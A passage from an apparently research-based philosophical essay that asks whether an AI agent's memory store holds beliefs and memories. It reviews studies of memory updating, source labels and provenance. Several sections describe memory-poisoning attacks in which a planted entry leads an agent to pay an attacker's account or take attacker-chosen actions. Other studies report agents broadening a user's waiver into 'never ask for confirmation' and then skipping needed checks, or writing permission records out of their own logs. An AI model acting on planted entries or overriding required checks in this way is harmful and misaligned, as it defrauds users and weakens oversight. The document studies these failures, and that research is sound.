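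Weiskopf doesn't require the updating to be quick, unconscious or similar to what a brain does. Waldo might meet the requirement by checking every page of his notebook each time he wrote a new sentence. Weiskopf thinks hardly anyone does this, and that it gets harder as the notebook grows. It is easier for an agent, whose code can search the store automatically after every message. So his argument is strong against an agent that only adds notes, but weaker against one that also reconciles them, if the reconciling works.

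Taken further, the argument also counts against fact D being a belief. If an email announced that France had moved its capital to Lyon, the model's weights would stay the same, and the agent would still say "Paris" in a new session. Anyone who denies that A is a belief because it doesn't change with the news has to explain why D is one.

### People's beliefs are divided too

The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true. Lewis thought his beliefs were in separate fragments, which guided him on different occasions. He corrected them once he put them together. On this view, failing to combine two beliefs doesn't show that either was missing. The access tables described earlier are one way to record such fragments.

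Andy Egan added that fragmentation can be useful to a thinker who sometimes picks up false beliefs, because it keeps an error from spreading. If the agent revised everything to fit the planted entry C, for example, it might also change the supplier's contact details and mark genuine invoices as suspicious. In a fragmented store, the damage may be limited to payments for which the agent retrieves C.

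*Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* similarly argues that when people say one thing and habitually do another, both the stated attitude and the habitual one are good candidates for belief, because both are integrated, though imperfectly, with the person's other attitudes. It disagrees with philosophers who count only the stated attitude as a belief because it seems better integrated.

Full integration is therefore too strict a requirement. Weiskopf agrees that people are far from consistent, but he thinks they meet a modest standard that notebooks fail. News about the museum normally changes a person's related beliefs, but it normally leaves the notebook unchanged. So it seems right to test whether an agent's related entries usually change with the news.

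### When entries combine

*MoM* (2026) classifies agent memory systems partly by whether they determine a fact's current value when new information arrives or when someone asks. An agent can also reconcile its notes in the background, for example every night. Suppose the email arrives at noon on Monday, saying that Dock 6 has replaced Dock 4, and the agent saves it. At 2 p.m. and again on Tuesday morning, drivers ask where to unload, each time in a new session.

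| When the agent reconciles its notes | Note A at 2 p.m. | Answer at 2 p.m. | Answer on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| As news arrives | Rewritten to Dock 6 | Dock 6 | Dock 6 |
| When it retrieves them | Still Dock 4 | Dock 6, if it finds and compares both notes | Same as on Monday |
| Every night | Still Dock 4 | Possibly Dock 4 | Dock 6 |

Reconciling entries on arrival is closest to what Weiskopf describes, since he holds that beliefs change even while they are in storage. Nightly maintenance also updates stored notes, but with a delay. An agent that reconciles only on retrieval never changes the note, and it integrates A only in the sense that its answers are correct. A dispositionalist could accept that as integration if it happened reliably. Rewriting early also has a drawback. *MoM* points out that a system that overwrites an old value with a wrong one can't recover the old value from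 memory.

### Finding several entries at once

Combining entries at retrieval gets harder as a task requires more of them. Suppose each entry the agent needs has an 80 percent chance of appearing in the search results, independently of the others. The chance of finding two is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent, and the chance of finding all five in a task that needs five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. An agent that looks dependable when tested on one fact at a time would therefore miss at least one entry in about two thirds of those five-entry tasks.

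In real searches, finding one entry is rarely independent of finding the other. If the same requests find both, the agent gets them together up to 80 percent of the time, but if the entries compete for the last place in the results, the figure can drop to 60 percent.

A second search helps if it fails for different reasons than the first, so repeating the search in nearly the same words would gain much less. If each search independently finds a given entry 80 percent of the time, at least one of them will find it 96 percent of the time. The agent then finds both of two entries 92 percent of the time and all of five entries 82 percent of the time. The first result can also supply words for the next search. For example, a driver's question may retrieve A, and a search for "Dock 4" may then find the closure.

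Links between notes have a larger effect. If A links to the closure notice and the agent follows links in both directions, finding either note is enough, and the chance of getting both rises from 64 to 96 percent. But a person or program has to create the link, and if only half of such pairs have one, the average chance is 80 percent. These figures leave out the chance that the model has both notes in its context and fails to connect them.

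### Changing one fact and checking the others

In *MEME*, Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent updates the facts that depend on a fact that has changed. They wrote 100 conversations, each spread over many sessions. In one, a user states a health condition and a medication, and gives a rule for which medication to take if the condition changes. Later, the condition changes. In "cascade" questions, the agent has to work out the new medication from the rule. In "absence" questions, there is no rule for the new situation, so the right answer is that the old fact is now uncertain. The agent got credit only if it had also known the old fact before the change.

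Six memory systems, all using the older model gpt-4.1-mini, averaged 62 percent on exact recall of a single fact, 3 percent on cascade questions and 1 percent on absence questions. The table shows the percentage scores for three of these systems and for two comparisons in which the model read the whole conversation.

| Set-up | Exact recall | Cascade | Absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 96 | 4 | 0 |
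| Mem0, which extracts separate facts | 67 | 3 | 0 |
| One file of notes that the model edits | 94 | 5 | 5 |
| Whole conversation, gpt-4.1-mini | 100 | 3 | 4 |
| Whole conversation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 | 5 | 35 |

In the last two rows, the models did badly even with everything in the context window, so retrieval was not the only obstacle. The tasks were solvable, since Claude Opus 4.7 scored 91 percent across all the question types when Jung and colleagues gave it only the relevant facts. In one case they traced, a system had stored the rule, the old value and the change, but its search returned only the rule and the old value.

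The biggest improvement came from using Opus 4.7 to manage the notes file. When a change came in, Opus worked out the consequence and wrote it into the file, so a later search could find it directly. This closed part of the gap, at about 70 times the cost. For the office agent, it would mean rewriting A and the forklift booking as soon as the email about Dock 4 arrived.

People often don't say when an old fact has changed. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models with three kinds of question about each of 400 scenarios, such as a user saying they cycle to work and months later mentioning a broken leg. For the office agent, the questions would be "Do deliveries still go to Dock 4?", "Since deliveries go to Dock 4, can you print the labels?" and "Where should tomorrow's pallet go?" The best model got 55.2 percent right overall. Models often accepted the outdated assumption in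 questions like the one about labels, and often failed to act on newer evidence they had.

*STALE* came with a prototype, CUPMem, that revises related memories when new information arrives. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) found that CUPMem still failed when writing responses to open requests, like the one about the pallet. The paper's remedy is for the agent to draft an answer, list what the draft assumes, and check each assumption against the store. This is integration on retrieval, with the draft determining what the agent looks for.

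*MemDerive* (2026) tests stated changes separately from implied ones. Across 106 changes, memory systems updated their answers for 82.4 percent of the stated changes and 41.1 percent of the implied ones. The systems kept between 91 and 93 percent of the answers that should have stayed the same, so their main fault was updating too few answers.

### Recording what depends on what

One remedy is to store the reasons for an entry along with it. Wang, Duan and Sun (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, studied agents that publish software and data and save the results of safety checks to avoid repeating them. A saved result can be correct when the agent writes it and become wrong later, because of a flaw in something the package relies on. An agent that stored its memories as separate facts published 62 percent of the items with such a hidden flaw. With Tether, a system that links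 each result to what it depends on, the agent published 0.3 percent of them and made 37 percent fewer checks than an agent that checked everything.

Tether did this well only when the agent learned of the dependency together with the result. When the two arrived in separate sessions, it published between 9.4 and 22.1 percent of the unsafe items, so finding the links is a large part of the problem. *PACMI* (2026) marks dependent memories as invalid when their evidence fails, but it uses links that annotators supplied. In *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026), a system infers the links from conversations and tests them by asking what would change if a fact were different.

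*Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) argues that no database system re-evaluates dependent facts when one fact changes. The memory system Zep marks outdated entries as no longer valid one link at a time, so when a project deadline changes, it doesn't invalidate the entries for meetings planned around the old deadline.

### Tasks that build on earlier sessions

*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents combine information over a series of actions. Its 701 tasks average about seven steps, with each step in its own session. In the shopping tasks, an agent makes six purchases that must be compatible, such as a television and then a stand that fits it. In other tasks, it plans a group trip as travelers with new wishes join, searches the web under a growing list of conditions, or proves a result from earlier ones.

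In the shopping tasks, agents with one of five memory systems made 41 percent of the purchases correctly on average but never completed a whole set. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the full history in its context window, got 79 percent of purchases right and completed 12 percent of the sets. If each of the six purchases in a set had an independent 79 percent chance of being right, it would have completed about 24 percent of the sets (0.79⁶). The lower figure is consistent with He and colleagues' finding that, across the tasks, success fell as later steps depended on more earlier ones.

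Adding a store didn't reliably beat giving the model its full history. It did help in the web searches, where the history of a single step could exceed 120,000 tokens. Agents with memory systems completed 15 percent of those tasks and agents with document retrieval completed 19 percent, compared with 4 percent for models reading the full history. No agent completed a group trip. *Harness the Memory* (2026) later ran the travel and mathematics tasks with a small open model and found them hard with every type of store.

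These scores are weaker evidence about integration than they look, since an agent can fail to prove a theorem for reasons unrelated to memory. But He and colleagues also identified cases where agents failed to recover what they needed and others where they had it but didn't use it.

### When all the evidence is in view

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, took retrieval out of the picture. They gave models a list of possible answers and a series of clues, all in the context window, and asked after each clue which answers were still possible. One task was to find a hidden rule about sets of three numbers, and the other was to find the fault in an electrical circuit. Because a program could compute the right answer at every turn, they could measure three kinds of mistake exactly:

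- Failed stay: the model changes its answer although the new clues add nothing.
- Failed update: somebody corrects an earlier clue, and the model doesn't revise its answer properly.
- Failed isolation: an irrelevant remark, such as an appeal to authority, leads the model away from an answer it otherwise gets right.

The table shows how often a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, made each mistake, in percent, before and after training that rewarded it for matching the right set of answers. Xu and colleagues counted an example as a failure if the model got it wrong in any of three attempts.

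| Mistake | Rule task, before | Rule task, after | Circuit task, before | Circuit task, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed stay | 47.0 | 6.0 | 43.2 | 12.1 |
| Failed update | 60.0 | 8.0 | 62.7 | 15.9 |
| Failed isolation | 83.7 | 18.6 | 95.4 | 16.3 |

Instructions to keep careful track of the evidence helped little and sometimes made things worse. Three larger models, including GPT-5.2, had error rates of 20 to 47 percent in a smaller trial of the rule task with irrelevant remarks. Updates also failed more often as more turns separated the mistaken clue from its correction.

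So an agent that retrieves both note A and the closure notice may still answer "Dock 4". Accounting for a closed dock is simpler than diagnosing a circuit, though, and most current models should manage it when the two notes are side by side. The results matter more for long sessions, where the correction arrives many messages after the agent first relied on A.

### Storing more than one possibility

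Most stores record one conclusion for each fact. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Belief Memory* that this makes errors reinforce themselves. For example, an agent that has noted "this service is broken" after a few timeouts stops trying the service, so it never finds out that the service was only busy. Their system, BeliefMem, stores several candidate conclusions, each with a number for how well the evidence supports it, and retrieves them together.

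When new evidence of strength d supports a conclusion with the number p, the new number is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − d), up to a maximum of 0.99.

Suppose BeliefMem stores "deliveries go to Dock 4" with a score of 0.8, and a driver's report supports it with a strength of 0.5. The score rises to 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If an email then says that deliveries go to Dock 6, BeliefMem cuts "Dock 4" to 0.25 and adds "Dock 6" at, say, 0.8. These scores add up to 1.05, so they can't be probabilities of mutually exclusive possibilities. Liao and colleagues describe them as confidence scores, which a language model estimates and they have not calibrated.

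In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, an agent with BeliefMem succeeded 59.9 percent of the time using half of the available memories, compared with 54.0 percent for the best competing system and 22.4 percent with no memory. When Liao and colleagues changed BeliefMem to store single conclusions instead, its success rate fell to 28.7 percent. They also planted false conclusions in the store, and BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many as a store of single conclusions did.

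Integration requires that entries can be revised and that related entries change with them. This method makes entries easier to revise, but it does less to update related ones, because new evidence changes only the rival answers to one question. For example, the email would lower the number for Dock 4 but leave a forklift booking at Dock 4 unchanged. Because the cut to 0.25 is fixed, a single false message can also undo a lot of good evidence, so an outsider who could plant C could use it to discredit the supplier's real account.

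### How many related facts are enough?

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) ask in *Defining Knowledge* whether a language model can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it doesn't know that he lives in Miami. The strictest definition they consider comes from the philosopher Crispin Sartwell, who holds that no belief can be held in isolation. In their version, a model knows a truth only if it is confident of that truth, believes everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that implies it is false.

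Llama 3 8B, a small model, was tested on the fact that platypuses are mammals. It agreed that they are and that they have fur, but it also answered that mammals don't lay eggs and that platypuses do. Those last two answers together imply that platypuses aren't mammals, so under the strict definition of knowledge, the model doesn't know that they are. Few people would meet that definition either, since nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs.

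Fierro and colleagues also give a weaker definition, drawn from J. L. Austin, which requires only that the model probably gets the relevant consequences right. Llama 3 meets this definition because "mammals don't lay eggs" is nearly always true and rarely misleads anyone. Experts disagree about which definition to use. In a survey of 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, 52 percent of the computer scientists but only a minority of the philosophers accepted that knowledge is just true belief.

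The weaker definition suggests a practical test for A. The assessor lists what should change if Dock 4 closes: the shipping labels, the forklift booking, the directions for suppliers and the warning to a driver already on the way. A copy of the agent then learns of the closure from an email that doesn't mention its notes. The assessor checks each item in a new session, once the same afternoon and once after any nightly maintenance. The list should also include things that shouldn't change, such as the refund policy, because an agent that doubts all its notes after any news isn't integrating them either.

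As with the test of a single entry, there is no threshold score for belief, but some items matter more than others. Forgetting the forklift booking could be an ordinary lapse. But if the agent tells the next driver to use Dock 4, and does so again the day after, A is functioning as an encapsulated state, even if the agent can recite it reliably.

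## Checking who wrote the entry

Suppose the office agent finds entry C whenever it has to pay the supplier, acts on it, and uses it to check invoices. C would then pass the tests for finding, using and combining entries, even though an outsider planted it. Clark and Chalmers raise the same problem when they ask whether Otto believes the new information if someone tampers with his notebook. They decline to give a categorical answer.

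If someone changes "53rd" to "51st" in Otto's notebook, Otto will walk to the wrong street because of an address he never accepted. Twin Otto's notebook also has the wrong address, but he accepted it when he wrote it down.

### Three ways into the store

An entry's provenance is who or what put it in the store, and how. In the example, the agent recorded its own conclusion (entry A), the developer loaded a document that the model may never have processed (entry B), and an outsider caused entry C to be stored.

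Of the four features of Otto's notebook, only past endorsement concerns how an entry got there, and only A clearly has it. The other three concern how the agent uses the entry now, so C can have all of them.

### The case for requiring past endorsement

One reason to require past endorsement is to avoid counting too much as belief. *Extended Belief and Extended Knowledge* (2014) discusses the worry, known as "cognitive bloat", that if ordinary notebooks and computers can hold beliefs under conditions that are easy to meet, we may have to credit people with far too much knowledge.

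Someone who buys a first-aid manual and leaves it unread on a shelf trusts it and would accept its advice on burns, but she doesn't believe that advice yet. The agent's handbook is similar, since the agent would accept any passage in it but may have read none.

The agent consults its handbook more often than she opens her manual, but frequent use may not be enough for belief. A pharmacist might check a reference work before filling every unfamiliar prescription and trust it completely. If she has never looked up a certain drug, we would say she can find the dose, but not that she already believes it is 5 milligrams. The requirement of past endorsement explains this, because she has never accepted that figure. This requirement also favors A over both B and C.

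### The case against

People acquire many beliefs without consciously accepting them. Someone may gather from a colleague's passing remarks that an office is moving, and later plan around the move without remembering that anyone mentioned it.

Clark and Chalmers mention that a surgeon might tamper with Inga's brain, to show that her memory isn't perfectly safe either. Suppose the surgeon made her remember the museum on 51st Street. She would walk there, give friends that address and be surprised to find no museum. It would be strange to deny that she believes the museum is there. If an altered brain can hold a new belief, an altered notebook can too, unless notebooks can't hold beliefs at all.

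The same reasoning applies to C. If the agent regularly retrieves C and pays the account it lists without checking, anyone predicting the next payment has to treat the agent as believing that the account is the supplier's.

A requirement about the past is also harder to defend for agents. The pharmacist will probably remember something about a dose she looks up, but after the agent answers a customer from B and the session ends, its weights and store may be exactly as they were before. An agent that has used B a hundred times can therefore be in the same state as one that has never used it. Anyone who says only the first agent believes B has to accept that two identical agents can have different beliefs because of their pasts alone. A developer could also copy note A into the store of a second agent that never heard from the manager, and both agents would send drivers to Dock 4 in the same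 situations.

In a footnote, Clark and Chalmers suggest two responses to the idea that history matters to belief. The first drops history and takes "constant use" to mean how the believer is disposed to use the information, not how often they have used it. B and C are then as good candidates for belief as A if the agent would use them as regularly. The second lets history count, as long as present features matter most. Past endorsement could then decide a close case, but an entry that guides the agent week after week could be a belief without it. The agent can therefore believe C under either response.

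### Belief, justification and responsibility

Some of the reluctance to say that the agent believes C comes from confusing three questions: whether the agent believes an entry, whether it has good enough grounds for the belief, and whether it is responsible for holding the belief.

A man who receives a forged bank letter and transfers his savings to the account listed in it does so because he believes the account is genuine. Whether his belief is justified depends on how convincing the letter is and whether he ignored warnings. The forger bears most of the responsibility, but nobody would defend the man by saying that he never believed the letter.

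C can likewise be a belief without being justified. The agent has poor grounds for C if its only basis is a message from someone with no authority to change payment details and the agent has confirmed nothing. The case is harder if the store has lost the source and C looks like an instruction from the accounts department. The agent may then reason well from what it can see, and the fault is in how the entry was recorded.

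B shows that an entry can have good support without past endorsement. The handbook sets the company's refund policy, so the agent has excellent grounds for relying on B the first time it reads the entry. A has past endorsement, but its support depends on how reliable the manager's word and the agent's note-taking are.

Responsibility depends on what the agent could have done and what its instructions required. Its belief in C helps to excuse the payment if it had no way to confirm the account, but not if it skipped a required call to the supplier. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If Otto's notebook holds his beliefs, someone who tampers with it changes his beliefs without his consent, which is worse than damaging a book.

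### Notes with mixed origins

The distinction between self-written and third-party entries is not always clear. The manager supplied the content of A, so A also depends on someone else's word. If the agent accepts a user's false statement and writes it down, the note is wrong even though the agent endorsed it when writing it.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, tested such notes on 1,600 tasks, using sixteen models in two agent programs. A user made a claim in one chat, and the agent then answered three questions in a new session to which the claim might be relevant. Its answers relied on the claim in 68.1 percent of runs where it had saved the claim and 35.6 percent of runs where it hadn't. Agents chose what to save, so part of the gap may reflect claims they were inclined to accept anyway. Newer models did much better. GPT-5.5's overall failure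 rates in the two programs were 71 and 53 percent, while GPT-6 Sol's were 15 and 13 percent.

In 38.8 percent of runs, the saved note gave the claim more authority than the user had given it. For example, an agent might shorten "the supplier's clerk said that payment is due in 60 days" to "payment is due in 60 days". The original sentence can be true even if the clerk was wrong, and the agent can believe it without believing the clerk. The shortened note presents the clerk's claim as fact.

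Agents also distort what users tell them when nobody is trying to mislead them. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), agents did minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking, and the agent wrote a note. Of 599 such notes, 93 percent were broader than the user's instruction. One, which ended with "Just proceed," recorded that the user didn't want to be consulted before actions such as deletions.

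The experimenters then automatically loaded the notes into new sessions with simulated high-stakes tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without a necessary check in 66 to 81 percent of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 35 to 58 percent, compared with under 1 percent without a memory. When the agents had the original conversation instead of a note, the rates were 10 to 60 percent, so they overgeneralized when reading stored material as well as when writing notes.

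*Remembered as Brief* (2026) found a similar change in notes about users. After a passing remark in an unrelated chat, 78 to 100 percent of notes, depending on the model, recorded a trait such as anxiety about numbers, compared with at most 5 percent without the remark. Only some models then behaved differently because of the recorded trait, and the effect was clear for just one.

These notes complicate past endorsement. If a user waives confirmation for one deletion and the agent writes "never ask for confirmation", the agent has recorded something the user never told it. The agent arguably endorsed the broader rule by writing it down, but that doesn't show that the rule accurately records what the user wanted.

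Some notes come from another copy of the model or from an earlier version. If ten sessions share one store, a note from any of them belongs to the agent as a whole, but to the other sessions it is more like a message from a colleague. If the developer replaces the model, the new one has never accepted the manager's word about Dock 4 and might have been more cautious. The agent as a whole can still keep its belief if the new model also accepts A when it retrieves it.

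Asking the model who wrote a note may not help. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave six open models a series of word pairs. In some pairs the experimenters supplied the second word, and in others the model did. The models later correctly identified the source of 66 percent of the supplied words but only 48 percent of their own. These models were fairly small or old, but *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) found that people also misremember whether they or an AI came up with an idea, and are overconfident about it.

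Sometimes a separate program writes the entry. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes assistants whose model saves its own memories from those where a memory manager observes the conversation and selects what to keep. With a memory manager, the model that talks to users may never have accepted the summary. The manager is also part of the agent, but it can write a summary without judging that the contents are true.

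Summaries can also leave out where a claim came from. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, wrote pairs of conversations containing the same claim. In one, the user stated it, and in the other it came from a source that couldn't settle the matter, such as an outside report. They tested seven sets of instructions for writing memories with seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some entries implied more authority than their source had. This happened to 17.8 percent of the poorly sourced claims on average. The models saved only 26 percent of those claims, so about two thirds of the saved ones had this fault.

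Even an agent's record of its own actions can mislead it. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent's action logs were fed back into the history it used to write memories. The agent created 171 records of permission based only on its own log lines, compared with 4 in a control that used neutral text. The main effect was that the agent carried out fewer legitimate requests, while unauthorized actions rose by less than three percentage points.

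An assessor therefore needs to record who supplied the information, who wrote the entry and whether anything in the agent accepted it first:

| Entry | Source of the information | Writer | Accepted before storage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | Warehouse manager | The agent's model | Yes |
| Passage B | The company | The developer | No |
| Entry C | An outsider | Varies | Not necessarily |
| A user's false claim | The user | The agent's model | Often |
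| Note from before an upgrade | Varies | The earlier model | By the earlier model |
| Automatic summary | Anyone in the conversation | A separate program | Not necessarily |

### How often agents act on planted entries

Agents often act on planted entries. Pulipaka and colleagues found that once an agent retrieved one, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60 to 89 percent of tests, depending on the model. Models differed more in how often they stored such entries. GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 15 of 200 in the set of tests about agents' actions.

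In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed planted information through 155 series of sessions with five memory systems. All five were vulnerable, but to very different degrees. The benchmark separately tracks cases where the original entry persists and cases where the agent copies its content into new entries. Checking only who wrote the new entries would miss the problem, because the agent wrote them but their content came from an outsider.

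### Whether source labels help

When Zhan and colleagues gave agents poorly sourced claims with all trace of the source removed, the agents took unauthorized actions in 50.3 percent of cases on average. In a separate test of the whole process, from conversation to action, the rate was 16.9 percent without labels. It fell to zero when the system saved each entry with a label showing what its source could authorize. Success on legitimate tasks stayed at about 40 percent with or without labels. This low success rate suggests many claims, good and bad, never reached the agent, so the labels had fewer errors to prevent than in the first test.

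A label can affect how much a model relies on an entry even if it doesn't state the source's credentials. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) gave models outdated notes and found that removing the label "notes" made models of every size rely on them more. Making the source look more impressive had little effect. By contrast, *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 open models conflicting pairs of claims about invented people and things, and found that they generally preferred claims from government sources and newspapers to claims from individuals and social media users. However, repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference.

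A label lets the agent take an entry's history into account. If the agent reads "unverified email" beside the account in C and refuses to pay, it does not endorse C, and it believes at most that someone sent those details. An assessor can test whether the label affects belief by giving two copies of the agent the same account details, one attributing them to the accounts department and the other to an unknown sender. If both copies pay, the source makes no difference to what the agent believes, although it still affects whether the belief is justified.

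Another approach is to limit who can write to the store. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) recommends that users be able to add and delete an agent's memories of events, and that the agent be unable to edit them. But if the rule also covered facts, the agent couldn't correct note A when Dock 4 closed, and its store would contain entries that users had added and the agent had never accepted.

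### Giving poorly sourced entries less weight

A system can also let the source determine how much an entry changes the agent's confidence. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, describes Nous, a memory that stores a probability for each possible answer to a question. Each new report has a trust value between 0 and 1. Nous estimates one value from the source and another from how confidently the report is worded, then uses the lower of the two. Using the lower value matters because anyone can sound confident. When trust was judged by wording alone, false statements phrased with authority received an average of 0.96, while hedged ones received 0.25.

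When there are two possible answers, a report multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by

r / (1 − r).

Suppose the agent starts with even odds between the supplier's real account and the one in C. Four reports with a trust of 0.9 support the real account. Each multiplies that account's odds by 9, which brings them to 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1. A false report with a trust of 0.2 multiplies the false account's odds by 0.25, so it counts against the account it names, and repeating it lowers the odds further. At a trust of 0.5, a report changes nothing. At 0.6, a false report multiplies the false account's odds by 1.5, and 22 of them would outweigh the four true ones.

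Singh simulated this contest by setting four trusted reports against up to 50 false ones from a source with a trust of 0.2. The table shows how often the false answer won, in percent.

| Updating rule | 1 false report | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the latest answer | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Keep the most common answer | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trust confident wording | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
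| Cap trust by source | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The protection holds for sources with trust values up to 0.5 and fails above about 0.55. It also fails if false information passes through a trusted tool and takes on that tool's trust value. Preventing this requires tracing information to its original source, which Nous does not do. Singh assigned the trust values by hand, but a real system would have to work them out.

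The cap can also block correct updates. When these came from a source with a trust of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100 to 54 percent on average, and to 21 percent where there was the most conflicting information. This happens because the formula multiplies the odds of an answer by about 0.43 when a report with a trust of 0.3 supports it, so a true correction makes Nous more confident in the old answer. People usually treat a rumor as weak evidence for a claim, or ignore it, unless they think the source is more often wrong than right. If the warehouse manager reported the closure of Dock 4 from an unfamiliar address, an agent with this memory could become more certain that Dock 4 was open.

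## Deciding whether retrieval counts as remembering

People can know about something that happened to them without remembering it. *Extended and Constructive Remembering* (Sutton and Windhorst, 2009) gives the example of someone who was stung by a bee at 18 months and knows about it only from family stories. When an agent retrieves a record of its own past, we can similarly ask whether it remembers the events or only knows about them.

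Suppose the office agent refunds a customer $40 for a broken lamp on Wednesday. The model reads the complaint, calls the payment tool and reads the confirmation, and the agent's code saves all of this in a log. A week later, the manager asks about the lamp, and the agent finds the log and answers correctly. The agent may remember making the refund or may only have looked it up.

### What the causal theory requires

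The best-known philosophical account of remembering comes from a 1966 paper by C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher, called "Remembering". It gives three conditions for remembering an event such as a car accident:

- The person now represents the event, within certain limits of accuracy.
- The person observed the event.
- The experience helped to produce a state in the person, or a series of states, that now helps to produce the representation.

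A state that provides this link is a memory trace. Michaelian and Robins show why the theory needs one in *Beyond the Causal Theory?*, using the example of Roger, who attends a magic show and later loses all memory of it in an accident. He then makes up a story that happens to match the show in every detail. He did see the show and his story is accurate, but he is imagining, not remembering, because the show had no part in producing the story.

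Martin and Deutscher say the experience must be "operative" in producing the representation. A cause can be operative even if something else would have produced the same result without it. To find out whether a log is operative, an assessor should therefore change a detail in it, such as the refund amount, as in the earlier test of note A.

They also require the trace to be a "structural analogue" of the event. Sutton and Windhorst explain that this means only that the trace has at least as many features as the details the person can recount. The requirement rules out a case in which a hypnotist at the magic show makes Roger ready to believe anything he later hears about it. The show helps produce his accurate account, but the state it left in him contains no information about the show. Many philosophers now find this requirement too specific and require only a memory trace.

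Wednesday's log easily has enough features to support "I refunded $40 for a lamp". If the agent adds that the customer sounded upset, but nothing in the log suggests this, the agent doesn't remember that detail, even if it is true.

Remembering in this sense doesn't require believing, as Aizawa's example of Dotto also suggested. In *Propping up the Causal Theory*, Langland-Hassan discusses another of Martin and Deutscher's examples, in which a painter thinks he is inventing a scene that actually comes from his childhood. Martin and Deutscher hold that he remembers the scene, although he doesn't believe it ever existed. Similarly, if asked for a fictional story about customer service, the office agent could use Wednesday's log without treating it as a record of real events.

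The philosopher Dorothea Debus objects that the painter only seems to remember. She thinks a memory has to be something the person would take into account when judging what happened. Michaelian and Robins suggest that her requirement may distinguish memory for events from memory for facts, rather than memory from other states.

### Recalling an event or reading an old diary

Martin and Deutscher use an example to distinguish remembering from relearning. Kent tells his friend Gray about an accident he was in, and then a second accident destroys his memory of the first. Gray tells him what he had said about it. Later, Kent forgets this conversation but keeps the information, and he thinks he remembers the first accident. His experience of that accident did cause his present account, but only because he told Gray and Gray told him. No trace of the experience itself survived in Kent.

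An agent could be in Kent's position if it emailed Wednesday's log to the manager, the developer wiped the store, and the manager pasted the text back in. Langland-Hassan suggests that Kent's case can be excluded from remembering by requiring every state in the series to be of the same kind, because Kent's information passed from a brain into speech and back. That requirement wouldn't exclude the agent's case, because the log, the email and the restored entry are all text. The better reason to call the agent's case relearning is that the agent had lost the information and got it back from someone else. If the agent had restored the log from its own backup, it would never have lost the information.

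In the ordinary case, the log stays in the store all week. The agent might still be like someone who reads about a forgotten day in an old diary. Sometimes a diary helps the reader recall things that aren't on the page. Deutscher describes a version of Kent's story in which this happens as Gray talks, and he counts it as remembering. If the log is all that remains of Wednesday, this can't happen to the office agent, because the refund didn't change the model's weights.

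In one of Martin and Deutscher's examples, a student who can't remember some chemical formulas burns them into his palm with a hot needle and feels the marks during the exam. The link between his reading and his answers stays within his body, but he remembers only what he inscribed, not what he read in the book. In another example, imaginary creatures receive metal boxes at birth and can remember nothing without them. When connected to the boxes, they "remember as we do", without asking them questions, and Martin and Deutscher accept that they really remember.

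The agent as a whole is more like the creatures than the student. It searches for sentences and reads them, as the student does, but it has no other way of keeping what happened on Wednesday, whereas the student uses the marks as a substitute for his normal memory. The model also first learned about the refund by reading the complaint and the confirmation, so a verbatim log gives it much the same input again. The model on its own is closer to the diary reader, because it kept nothing from Wednesday and learns about the refund by reading the stored text.

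### Remembering as reliable imagining

The philosopher Kourken Michaelian denies that remembering requires a trace of the event. *Naturalism and Simulationism in the Philosophy of Memory*, by Andonovski and Michaelian, gives two requirements for remembering under his 2016 simulation theory. The person must now represent an episode, and the representation must come from a properly functioning "episodic construction system" that aims to represent an episode from the person's own past. The system functions properly if it tends to produce accurate representations under normal conditions.

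The theory draws on research in psychology and neuroscience showing that remembering the past and imagining the future engage many of the same brain networks, and that people with amnesia often have trouble imagining new events. Memories also take in material from other sources, including what people hear afterward. Andonovski and Michaelian conclude that a single system builds both memories and imagined scenes. This system often uses information from the original experience, but sometimes it can build a memory from other sources alone. Someone could remember a childhood birthday party by putting together what they know of similar parties, even if they retain no information from that day.

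In 2022 Michaelian dropped the requirement that a remembered episode belong to the person's own past. On this view, someone can in principle remember what their grandparents went through in the Second World War, although accurate memories of this kind will be very rare. *Eliminating episodic memory* (Andonovski et al., 2024) points out that if remembering and imagining share one system, memory for events may not be a real kind of thing.

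Language models partly fit this account, since the same model writes true reports and invented stories. But research on human brains can't show that a model is reliable about an agent's past, so that needs its own test. Suppose an agent handled 100 complaints and gave refunds for 60 of them. Without any records, it could say "I gave a refund" every time and be right in 60 cases, so it has to do better than that to count as reliable.

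Now suppose it is right in 90 cases, including 54 of the 60 refunds and 36 of the 40 complaints that ended without one. It then reports 58 refunds, of which 54 are real:

P(refund | report of a refund) = 54/58 ≈ 0.93, compared with P(refund) = 0.60.

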